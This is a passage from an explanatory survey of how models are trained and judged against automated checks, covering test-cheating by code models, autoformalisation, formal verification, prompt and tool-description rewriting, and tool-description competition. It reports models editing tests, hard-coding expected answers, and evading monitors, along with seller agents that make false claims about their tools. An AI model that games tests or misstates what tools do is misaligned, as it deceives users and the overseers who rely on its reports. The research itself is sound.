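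GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the short algorithm problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off version. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

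Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others recognised the tested inputs and returned the expected answers, changed how the program compares values, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of these methods.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where the tests mostly agree with the request. They also come from finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't show that training on tests caused the behaviour. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But tests and requests also conflict in real work, because test suites go out of date. A task that is too hard for the model creates a similar choice between failing honestly and passing by a trick.

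How often the models cheated depended partly on the prompt's wording. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them only to implement the function and leave the tests alone. The strict prompt cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. It helped less on larger projects, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt and 66% with the looser one.

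It worked better there when Zhong and colleagues let the models submit a short message that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

PPOCoder's reward gives a model no credit for reporting a bad test. If a test contradicts the request, a program that follows the request gets −0.3 and one that special-cases the test gets +1. A model that explains the contradiction instead of writing a working program gets −1. A developer who wants a model to report bad tests would need to reward those reports, and would also need some tasks with tests known to be wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to get the reward by flagging every test.

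### Hidden tests and generated tests

Hiding the tests brought the rate of successful cheating close to zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. It also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks, probably because tests often specify details that the written description leaves open. Making the tests read-only instead restored that performance. It also kept models from editing the tests, which helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't stop them from special-casing.

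Hidden tests catch some mistakes more reliably than others. If the library's hidden tests use random days between 0 and 60, the stored-answers program would pass one test about 10% of the time and two about 1% of the time. The program without a maximum would pass five about 2% of the time. But a program that is wrong for only one day would pass 20 different tests two-thirds of the time.

A tester who works from the specification can write tests for the places where mistakes are likely. The late-fee rule changes after day 3 and reaches its maximum on day 28, so a good tester would try days 3, 4, 28 and 29. These four tests do better here than 20 random ones. The day 4 test catches both the stored answers and the program with an extra free day, and the day 29 test catches the missing maximum.

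The same misreading can end up in both the program and the tests. For example, a model might take the request to mean that a book more than three days late is charged for every day, including the free days. Its program would charge 200 cents for ten days, its tests would expect 200, and the tests would pass. The volunteer would spot the error immediately on seeing "10 days late: €2.00", but would probably miss it in the code.

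Some researchers now train a model that writes code together with one that writes tests. Bruches and colleagues describe UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch the other's bugs, while the other learns to pass them. A small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. Another system, CURE, uses a similar method but doesn't need correct programs for comparison. This kind of training should be good at finding crashes and inconsistencies, but it can't determine which of two consistent readings the volunteer meant, because neither model gets new information from the volunteer.

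Averaged over all the models, letting them resubmit after failed tests raised the honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also tried using LLM monitors to detect cheating, which caught 86% to 89% of it on the algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects. Training on checked answers can also make a model's reasoning harder for a monitor to follow.

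### Formal statements that mean something else

Requiring a proof would rule out the stored-answers program, since a proof can cover every number of days at once. But someone first has to translate the volunteer's sentence into a formal statement. Language models increasingly do this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation.

The checker can confirm that a statement is well formed, or "type-checks". It can't confirm that the statement matches the sentence it came from. Here are four attempts at the late-fee rule, where $d$ is the number of days late and $\text{fee}(d)$ is in cents:

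| Statement, for every $d$ | Kind of number | Which programs satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{fee}(d)\le 500$ | Natural (0, 1, 2, …) | Any program that respects the maximum, including one that always returns 0 |
| If $d<0$, then $\text{fee}(d)=0$ | Natural | Every program, because no natural number is below zero |
| $\text{fee}(d)=\min(500,\,20(d-3))$ | Natural | Only programs that charge the right fee |
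| $\text{fee}(d)=\min(500,\,20(d-3))$ | Integer | Only programs that pay 60 cents to someone who returns a book on time |

The last two rows contain the same formula. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so $2-3$ is 0 and a borrower who is two days late correctly owes nothing. With integers, $0-3$ is −3 and the fee for a punctual borrower is −60 cents. All four statements type-check, so a model trained to produce statements that type-check would receive full reward for any of them.

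Requiring a proof as well makes things worse if the same model writes the statement to be proved. The rule about negative days is true of every program and takes one line to prove, so proving it is the easiest way to earn the reward. Developers can avoid this by setting the statement before training and rewarding only the program and the proof.

The newsletter *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* covers Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks with one attempt each. It wrote sound and complete specifications, which rule out every wrong result and allow every right one, for 51.0% of the tasks, and completed a proof for only 3.6%.

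By 2026, models wrote much better specifications for small problems. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short problems, each with a specification written by a person. A model must write its own specification and prove that it is equivalent to the human one. ScienceToStartup quotes an evaluation in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and the benchmark's equivalence scoring also accepted 81.3%.

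The gap of about 17 points is hard to interpret. A failed equivalence proof could mean that the model's specification is wrong, that the human one is wrong, or that the two agree and the model couldn't prove it. "Arguably valid" also depends on how someone reads the problem. The tasks are small and clearly described. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a verification tool for a more realistic job, deriving properties from written requirements, which the paper describes as difficult to automate.

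The difficulty of a proof can also create pressure to change a statement that is already right. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a formal model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, sometimes because of a choice as small as which end of a list it starts from. Rewriting the statement is a normal fix, but each rewrite may alter its meaning.

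### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on many open-source libraries. As EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected outcomes of existing tests at 239 entry points into formal properties. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them step by step against the properties. Each proof covers every input under 64 MB, far more than a fuzzer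 could try, and must show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The work took a few weeks.

The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that they total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

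The guarantee applies only to a model of Linux on RISC-V, a family of chips much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Each program runs on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. OpenNET lists threading, libraries loaded at run time and hardware faults as risks the proofs don't cover. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched program, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those it couldn't prove, and has invited outsiders to check them.

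The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 Linux program. Because the proof is about the compiled program, a compiler bug can't undermine it.

Better coverage of chips wouldn't change what the properties check, though. An XML library that silently dropped every second entry would satisfy a no-crash property unless the fuzz test included an assertion about entries. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs like this one, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest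 methods worked best.

Parts of the 123-library project went beyond crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. The team then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, all known edge cases.

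The proof showed that the interpreter matched the specification, and ordinary testing checked the specification against real Python. Both projects had an authoritative reference to compare with, either a published standard or a program that millions of people already rely on. Most requests to a code model have no such reference, like the one from the library volunteer, who has only one sentence and a memory of last August.

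### Reviewing specifications instead of programs

If reliable proofs are easy to produce, people could stop reading generated code and read only the specification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would prefer this to human review of AI-written code. Hallucinations in a proof are tolerable because the checker will reject the result and the model will have to try again.

This works very well in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in September 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement it proves, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is above 2, fits on one line, and a schoolchild could check that line against the original theorem.

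Software specifications are rarely that short. They have to describe the machine, the environment and what counts as correct behaviour, and any of these descriptions can be wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a software package and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and modelling. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the other evidence.

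In a case from April 2026, quoted in a link post on jmason.ie (2026), someone tested a program that Lean had proved correct. The proved code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tester found two bugs. One was in the C++ runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct. The other let an attacker make the program unusable. The proofs didn't cover it because nobody had written a specification for it, an omission that a reviewer could miss even after checking every line of the existing specification.

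In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". One remedy is to audit what a proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. SP1's announcement listed some of the assumptions, including the correctness of certain lookup tables and of the mechanism that connects separately proved parts. The Foundation then catalogued the axioms in the code, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This takes skill, but far less reading than going through the proofs.

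Another remedy is to test the formal model before proving anything about it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line and compare each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A function counts as finished only after a second agent checks the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

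The comparison with real Python is the stronger check, since two agents may share a misunderstanding. But a faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes, so a person has to decide which behaviour is a bug. Proofs can also rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, every proof about a function that counts the numbers in a range assumes that the step between numbers isn't zero, which is stated in a comment. That assumption is reasonable if something else prevents a zero step.

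The library volunteer can't read Lean and has no reason to learn it, so a builder could instead show worked examples of what the specification implies. "17 days late: €2.80" would look fine to the volunteer, but "Due 1 August, returned 18 August: €2.80" might remind them that the library was closed during that time.

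## Writing prompts and tool descriptions for another model

When one model writes text for another, the main way to learn which wording works is to try it and record how the second model responds. This is because language models have no published rules for what they accept, whereas a developer can look up the rules that a compiler or proof checker follows.

Developers train models to write prompts and tool descriptions for other models. Suppose a choir secretary types "tell everyone rehearsal is at 7 this Thursday" into an assistant. A prompt rewriter may expand this request before a larger model reads it. The larger model acts as an agent, meaning it gets things done by calling tools, such as an address book or an email service. It chooses a tool mostly by reading a short description of what the tool does and a list of its parameters, the values the agent must supply.

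The first task is to rewrite a person's prompt so that the target model responds better. The second is to rewrite a tool's description so that agents choose the tool when they should and fill in its parameters correctly. A bad description can do more damage than a bad prompt rewrite because it can affect everyone whose agent reads it, instead of spoiling a single request.

### Rewriting a person's prompt

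*QueryAligner* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people and language models prefer different phrasing. Its rewriter uses BART, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards.

A large language model helps create the training examples. It receives passages that probably answer a person's question and writes five questions that the passages would answer. The one closest in meaning to the original question becomes the target. In the first training phase, which is supervised, BART learns to turn the person's question into the target. It can copy words from the input, which helps it keep names and technical terms.

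This assumes that a model responds best to questions phrased the way it would phrase them. The second phase uses reinforcement learning to bring in evidence of what works, with the reward

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{sim}} + w_2 r_{\text{llm}} + w_3 r_{\text{fid}} + w_4 r_{\text{acc}}$$

where the $w$s are weights and

- $r_{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity between the vectors of the original and the rewrite;
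- $r_{\text{llm}}$ is the target model's own preference for the rewrite;
- $r_{\text{fid}}$ penalises the loss of important names or relationships;
- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the effect of the rewrite on whether the model answers correctly.

A limit on KL divergence keeps the rewriter close to its supervised version.

The first and third terms are meant to preserve meaning, but both can miss changes to it. Suppose the choir secretary's message becomes "Inform all choir members that rehearsals are on Thursdays at 7 pm". The rewrite keeps the people, the day and the time, and its vector would probably be close to the original's, but it turns a one-off change into a weekly arrangement. The accuracy term might catch such a change in a trivia question with a known answer, but the secretary's request has no known answer to check against.

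Ma, Wang and colleagues tested the system on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers from retrieved documents:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as typed | 50.7% | 77.2% | 93.8% |
| Direct rewriting by a language model | 52.9% | 79.6% | 94.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | 53.7% | 81.4% | 95.3% |
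| QueryAligner without chain of thought | 53.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| QueryAligner | 54.8% | 82.6% | 95.4% |

Rephrase and Respond, which needs no training, has the answering model restate and expand the question before answering. QueryAligner beat it by about one point on the first two datasets and by 0.1 on the third. Without chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning), QueryAligner did worse than Rephrase and Respond on all three, and slightly worse on PubMedQA than no rewriting at all. So a fair amount of its advantage may come from the reasoning rather than the trained rewriter.

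The supervised phase was essential. Without it, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 33.5%, far below the score for the original questions, compared with 51.5% when only reinforcement learning was removed. The rewriter also did not always work well on new subjects. A version trained on HotpotQA and adapted with a tenth of PubMedQA's data lowered PubMedQA accuracy by about 0.3 points.

Human evaluators gave the rewrites an average of 4.8 out of 5 for preserving information, which suggests the rewrites left little out. But the evaluators scored nothing else, and the rewrites were 21% longer than the originals, so they could have added things the user didn't mean.

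*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes Promptist, an earlier system for image generation that was also trained in two phases. It is a small language model fine-tuned on prompts that people had carefully engineered, then trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward combines a predicted aesthetic score for the image with CLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the person's original words, not the rewritten prompt. RaFe used the same safeguard in search. The aesthetic score reflects general taste, though, so Promptist may add a sunset when someone wants a drab photo of a car park.

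Automatic prompt optimisers usually work on a developer's standing instructions instead of each person's request. GEPA, a recent example, runs a system on sample tasks, has a language model read the results and propose changes to the instructions, and keeps the versions that do best on different tasks. The result is ordinary text, so a developer can read an edit and reject it.

The person making the request rarely gets that chance. QueryAligner doesn't show users the rewrite. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image service returned its revised prompt to developers with the image, but they couldn't turn the revision off. Showing the rewrite would help with mistakes like the choir's, because the secretary would immediately spot "rehearsals are on Thursdays". It would help less with a long paragraph of lighting and lens terms.

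### What agents need from a description

Developers have mostly written tool descriptions for other developers, who can work out what a vague one means. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up the year a scientific work appeared. When a user asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent entered the name of the law as the title. With a description that required the work's full title, it correctly entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

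It is hard to say in general what a tool description should include. *DocsChisel* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 datasets and found 17 kinds of information. Only the tool's name and a statement of what it does appeared in all 14. Restrictions on when to call a tool appeared in two.

Adding or removing one kind of information at a time changed the agents' task success rate by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the direction often depended on the agent. Removing the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 17 kinds of information, 12 helped some of the three models but not others. A description tuned for one agent may therefore be worse for another.

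### Learning from an agent's mistakes

Three systems from 2026 rewrite descriptions using evidence of what went wrong. Two are Trace-Free+, from Guo and colleagues, and DocsChisel, from Lu and colleagues. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, from Microsoft, which works on an assistant for company group chats.

| System | Evidence | Diagnosis | Rewrite | Re-test |
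|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-Free+ | Records of an agent's successful and failed tool calls | A program extracts general rules from the failures | A small model learns from the improved descriptions, then rewrites other tools' descriptions | Tasks with tools that the small model never saw in training |
| DocsChisel | Records of failed tasks | A language model names the parts of the documentation that may be responsible | A language model adds, removes or refines those parts | The agent repeats the tasks after each of five rounds |
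| Microsoft's single rewrite | Requests that went to the wrong tool | A language model looks for patterns in the errors | The same model writes one new description | A separate set of requests |

DocsChisel and the Microsoft system need fresh evidence for every tool. Trace-Free+ does not, which matters when a tool is new or trial runs would be unsafe. Guo and colleagues collected 5,576 working tools, set aside 4,585 for testing and generated 2,189 multi-step requests for the rest. An agent attempted the requests, and its failures guided the improved descriptions. The team then trained a four-billion-parameter model to write such descriptions. Most early training examples included a summary of the agent's attempts, but that share fell until the model mostly had to work from the original documentation alone, as it would in use.

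On multi-step tasks in StableToolBench, GPT-4.1 completed every step 44.6% of the time with the new descriptions and 33.5% with the originals. General writing guidelines alone raised the rate to 41.5%. Gradually withdrawing summaries added little on these tasks, since a version trained without any summaries reached 44.1%. It helped much more on film-database tasks from a different benchmark, where the success rate was 74.9% with gradual withdrawal, 57.7% without it and 49.5% with the original descriptions.

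The new descriptions were especially useful in large catalogues. With up to 150 extra tools available, average success on multi-step tasks was 61% higher, in relative terms, than with the original descriptions. The improvement was smaller for agents that already did well. On another benchmark, the new descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 1.4 points, to 86.4%.

The main risk is that the trained model will invent restrictions. For a tool whose whole description was "Get Walk Score", it added that two parameters accept only the text "1" and that the tool should not be used for live traffic data. It had inferred these rules from patterns in other tools. Guo and colleagues think their examples are correct, but they acknowledge that the model may make up restrictions and that they haven't measured how often it does. A false restriction could be worse than a vague description, because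 an agent that follows it will never try the value that would have worked. Running the tool a few times before publishing the description would catch many of these errors.

### Whether one rewrite is enough

The Microsoft assistant sends each request to one or more of nine tools, which the company calls skills. When two skills have similar descriptions, the assistant can choose the wrong one. For example, it might send a question about someone's manager to a general people search instead of the skill that looks up managers.

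Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a description of an assistant's skill from the skill's name, then revise it using requests that the assistant had wrongly sent to that skill or wrongly sent elsewhere. They tested the descriptions on 372 synthetic requests that product experts had labelled with the right skills. The average F1 score (out of 100) was 78.4 before revision, 79.2 after one rewrite, 79.2 with up to ten rounds and 79.4 with hand-tuned descriptions. In a timed comparison on one skill, manual tuning took two hours and the automated process took under four minutes.

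A single rewrite captured most of the available improvement in production, but that improvement was only one point. Each test replaced one skill's description and left the other eight hand-tuned, so the results don't show how the assistant would do with automatic descriptions for all nine. The comparison with repeated rewriting is even weaker, because seven of the nine skills already scored at least 90% in training and the ten-round procedure stopped before rewriting them.

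ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, is a better test of repeated rewriting. One rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points, ten rounds by 4.65 and thirty by 5.07. Many of the original descriptions were little more than placeholders, so well-written ones would probably improve less. The labels for the correct tool came from a language model's earlier attempts, and nobody checked every label by hand.

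Repetition alone also did little in DocsChisel, although the full system improved a lot over five rounds. In data-analysis tasks with a GPT-4o agent, its success rate reached 56% after five rounds, 80% more than the roughly 31% implied for the first round. The full system keeps notes on which failures it has seen and which edits helped, and passes them to later rounds and related tools. The reported ratios imply that a version without these notes rose only from about 30% to 32% over the same five rounds. DocsChisel also scores whole tasks, including the parameters, and the parameters may leave more to fix than the choice of tool.

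Lu and colleagues used 74 tools and 2,072 requests across nine subject areas, reserving 829 of the requests for the final test. Rewriting the documentation raised task success by an average of 96% relative to the original. Success depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. In data analysis, it was 56% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% with GLM-5 and 21% with GPT-4o. The full process took about 13 minutes per tool.

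Better descriptions can't fix every confusion between tools. If two tools can both email a choir, someone has to decide which one should. Zhou and colleagues argue that no description can separate two skills that are meant to do overlapping jobs, and that a large gap between training and test scores is a warning sign. They cite two skills whose training scores rose by about 30 points and say that neither beat the hand-tuned text on the test, but their own results put both slightly ahead of that text. The evidence is thin, but the advice is sensible.

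The best way to describe a tool also depends on how the agent finds it. On ToolBench, descriptions that a language model wrote without error feedback lowered F1 by about one point when the agent chose from a short fixed list, but raised it by about two points when a search first had to find candidates among thousands of tools. A description that makes a tool easier to find in a search may therefore make it harder to distinguish from similar tools.

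### Keeping the original documentation as an anchor

Repeated rewriting can slowly change what a tool description means. Suppose each rewrite of the description of the choir's email tool loses or distorts 3% of the facts in the text it starts from. After five rounds, 86% of the facts survive if each round starts from the previous round's text, compared with 97% if every round starts from the original.

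DocsChisel takes the second approach. It looks for failures under the latest version of the documentation but plans its edits against the original and applies them there, so round three doesn't build on an error introduced in round two. The rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to keep everything that the plan doesn't mention.

DocsChisel also re-runs the agent on separate validation requests and keeps a new version only if it does at least as well as the original. It records any task that used to succeed and now fails, and passes that record on to later rounds. But it used only 207 validation requests for 74 tools, so a tool could pass with just a few successes.

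The anchor is a good idea and requires almost nothing extra. Lu and colleagues didn't test DocsChisel without it, so nobody knows how much it contributed to the result. The anchor also preserves the original's mistakes unless they cause a visible failure. If the email tool's documentation doesn't mention that replies go to every recipient, and no test request involves replies, the optimised version will probably omit this too.

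### Descriptions written to win

All three systems reward a description for helping the agent complete a task or choose the tool labeled correct. A company that earns money whenever an agent calls its tool can use the same cycle of writing, testing and rewriting, but score each description by the number of calls it gets.

Editing a tool's description can greatly increase how often a model uses it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025, since retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*) offered models two tools that did the same thing and changed only one description. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool about 12 times as often as the other, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 11 times as often. Across ten models, every kind of edit in the final comparison gave some advantage on average over the original text.

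Models also have preferences that no provider has tried to create. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models groups of five interchangeable tools and measured how far their choices were from an even split:

$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac1K\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of tools and $P_i$ is the share of choices that tool $i$ receives. If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even. For preferences between tools, the seven models' average $\delta$ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Most models also favoured certain positions in the list.

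The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, although all the features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Abuse is hard to police because an honest writer would also bring a description closer to users' requests. Blankenstein and colleagues also trained a small model further on text full of references to one tool, and that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

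When the competing tools are identical, the user loses nothing by getting the better-advertised one. The harm depends on how much the tools differ. If wording moves a share $\Delta$ of choices from a tool that works with probability $c_A$ to one that works with probability $c_B$, the overall success rate falls by

$$\Delta\,(c_A-c_B)$$

as long as the shift is the same for easy and hard requests. Moving 43% of choices from a tool that works 92% of the time to one that works 83% of the time costs about 4 percentage points. If the second tool never works, the cost is 40 points.

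In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) added praise that made no checkable claims to one of two tool descriptions. This raised the tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. Wang calls the results provisional because independent raters have not finished checking the phrases, and both models are small.

Blankenstein and colleagues had found little sign that promotional wording mattered, but they only looked for correlations among 50 existing tools. Wang ran a stronger test by changing only the wording.

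Praise sometimes led the agent to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. This never happened when the tool covered the wrong region or language, but it did when the tool's numerical limit was too low for the task. Across four applications with such a limit, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's choices of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. One of the tasks, much like the choir's, was to email 120 people, and the weaker tool could reach only three of them. Praise raised the model's choices of that tool from 0% to 20%.

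### A market where agents write the listings

Researchers wrote the persuasive text in those experiments, but in *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents write it. They assigned a seller agent to each of twenty real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each seller saw its own tool's documentation and one real output, every competitor's description, and how many times buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. It was told only to get chosen more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

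Buyer agents then read the descriptions and picked a tool for each of 360 questions per platform, such as what a product costs or how many followers an account has. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would have worked. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none.

With all five models, sellers claimed that their tools returned more and more types of data, including some that the tools failed to return for most targets. With four of the models, buyers still succeeded about as often as before, because their choices mostly moved between capable tools. But the best tool's share of choices fell by at least ten points in seven of the ten combinations of model and platform.

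With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the descriptions became so alike that buyers often chose by position in the list. Their success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. The final descriptions averaged 4.7 claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram that the seller's own sample output contradicted. The other four models averaged 0.8 or fewer.

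Nobody trained these sellers for the task, but the feedback was the same as in training. Each round, they saw how often the buyer models had chosen them and wrote new text in response. The result was adversarial Goodhart. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers should test models as sellers before deploying them in that role.

The collapse is probably a worst case. The buyers saw no prices, reviews or vendor names, and each made a single choice in a fresh session, so they could never learn that a tool had failed. Real agents can often try a second tool. But a failed attempt still wastes time and money, and an agent with no memory between sessions may repeat the mistake.

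### Choosing tools by what they do

Some remedies change how tool descriptions are presented to agents. Wang tested listing a tool's limits in separate fields and hiding the sales text. When the weaker tool's description praised it, this change led GPT-5.4-nano to choose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%, in tasks that depended on a numerical limit. In an exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales-heavy text by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A general warning in the agent's instructions had a clear effect on only one of the five.

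Separate fields are easy to add and seem clearly worthwhile. They help keep praise out of tool descriptions, but providers can still lie in them. A provider who writes "maximum recipients: 500" in a field for a tool that stops at three will mislead the agent more effectively than a slogan would.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model pick out every tool that can do the job, then choosing one of those at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the model picked were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones. Random choice removes favouritism, including towards tools at the top of the list, which makes it fair when tools are equivalent, but it works poorly when their quality differs. The small model also relies on the tools' descriptions. If it had accepted every inflated claim in the Amazon market, it would have let all ten tools through, and buyers would have succeeded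 28% of the time.

The more fundamental remedy is to judge tools by their record. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can only partly solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest that agents pool reports of how tools have behaved, through a trusted third party or a decentralised system. In the Amazon market, a buyer who used such information to always choose a tool that could answer the question would have succeeded 98% of the time. Gathering it took 300 test runs for ten tools.

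A handful of trials is enough to identify a tool that never works, but a registry would need roughly 100 independent trials of each tool to tell one that works 92% of the time from one that works 83% of the time. New tools have no record, so unless the registry tests them itself or lets agents try them occasionally, the established tools will keep all the traffic.

A provider who knows the test inputs can also game its performance record by storing the right answers, just as a code model can memorise its unit tests, so the inputs should change. The tests also need known answers. Tang and colleagues counted a tool as successful if it found the right product and returned a valid value for the requested field. That was enough for their study, but a tool that returned last month's price could pass.

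*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working platform that applies some of these ideas to more than 2,700 scientific tools. One component generates test inputs, runs the tool and revises the tool's description to match the results. Outside contributors must supply test cases, including unusual ones, and human experts review the inputs and outputs before the platform accepts a tool. A commercial registry could at least run each tool automatically and reject any description that lists data missing from the output, which would have blocked many of the false claims in the Amazon market.

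Performance records help an agent find a tool that works, but they can't correct a misunderstanding about the job. An email service that reliably reaches all 120 singers would deserve to rank first, but it would still send the wrong message if the prompt rewriter had changed the day of every rehearsal to Thursday.

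## Writing documents that rankers prefer

The sellers in the tool market rewrote descriptions so that an agent would choose their tools. Website publishers similarly revise their documents to rank higher for a search query, and each revision changes what other publishers must do to keep up. Researchers call this competitive search.

A simple version of a publisher's payoff is

$$u_i = v\,P(\text{page } i \text{ ranks first}) - c\,e_i$$

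where $v$ is the value of first place, $c$ is the cost of a rewrite, and $e_i$ is 1 if publisher $i$ rewrites and 0 otherwise. The reader appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose two websites answer "how to descale a kettle" with the same correct instructions: boil equal parts vinegar and water, wait an hour, and rinse well. A page that repeats the query's wording outranks one that doesn't, and otherwise each page has an even chance. With $v=1$ and $c=0.1$, the payoffs to A and B are:

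| | B leaves its page alone | B rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its page alone | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.9 |
| A rewrites | 0.9, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each of the two publishers does better by rewriting, whatever the other does, so both rewrite and both end up worse off than if neither had. The reader gets the same instructions whether one, both or neither rewrites. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found the same prisoner's dilemma among publishers who planted manipulative text for language models to read.

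Real competitions last many rounds. In the earliest controlled one, which *CSP* (2025) describes, students competed as publishers and learned to imitate the documents that had ranked highest in earlier rounds. Imitation can spread good information, but *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that it also makes the collection less diverse. The competition may also never settle, because *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that when publishers edit one document to rank for several queries, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of documents that every publisher would leave unchanged.

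### Training a publisher on rankings

*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to win these competitions. The name stands for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback, although the training method is a variant of DPO. The model receives only the order of the documents, as a real publisher would, and not the ranker's scores.

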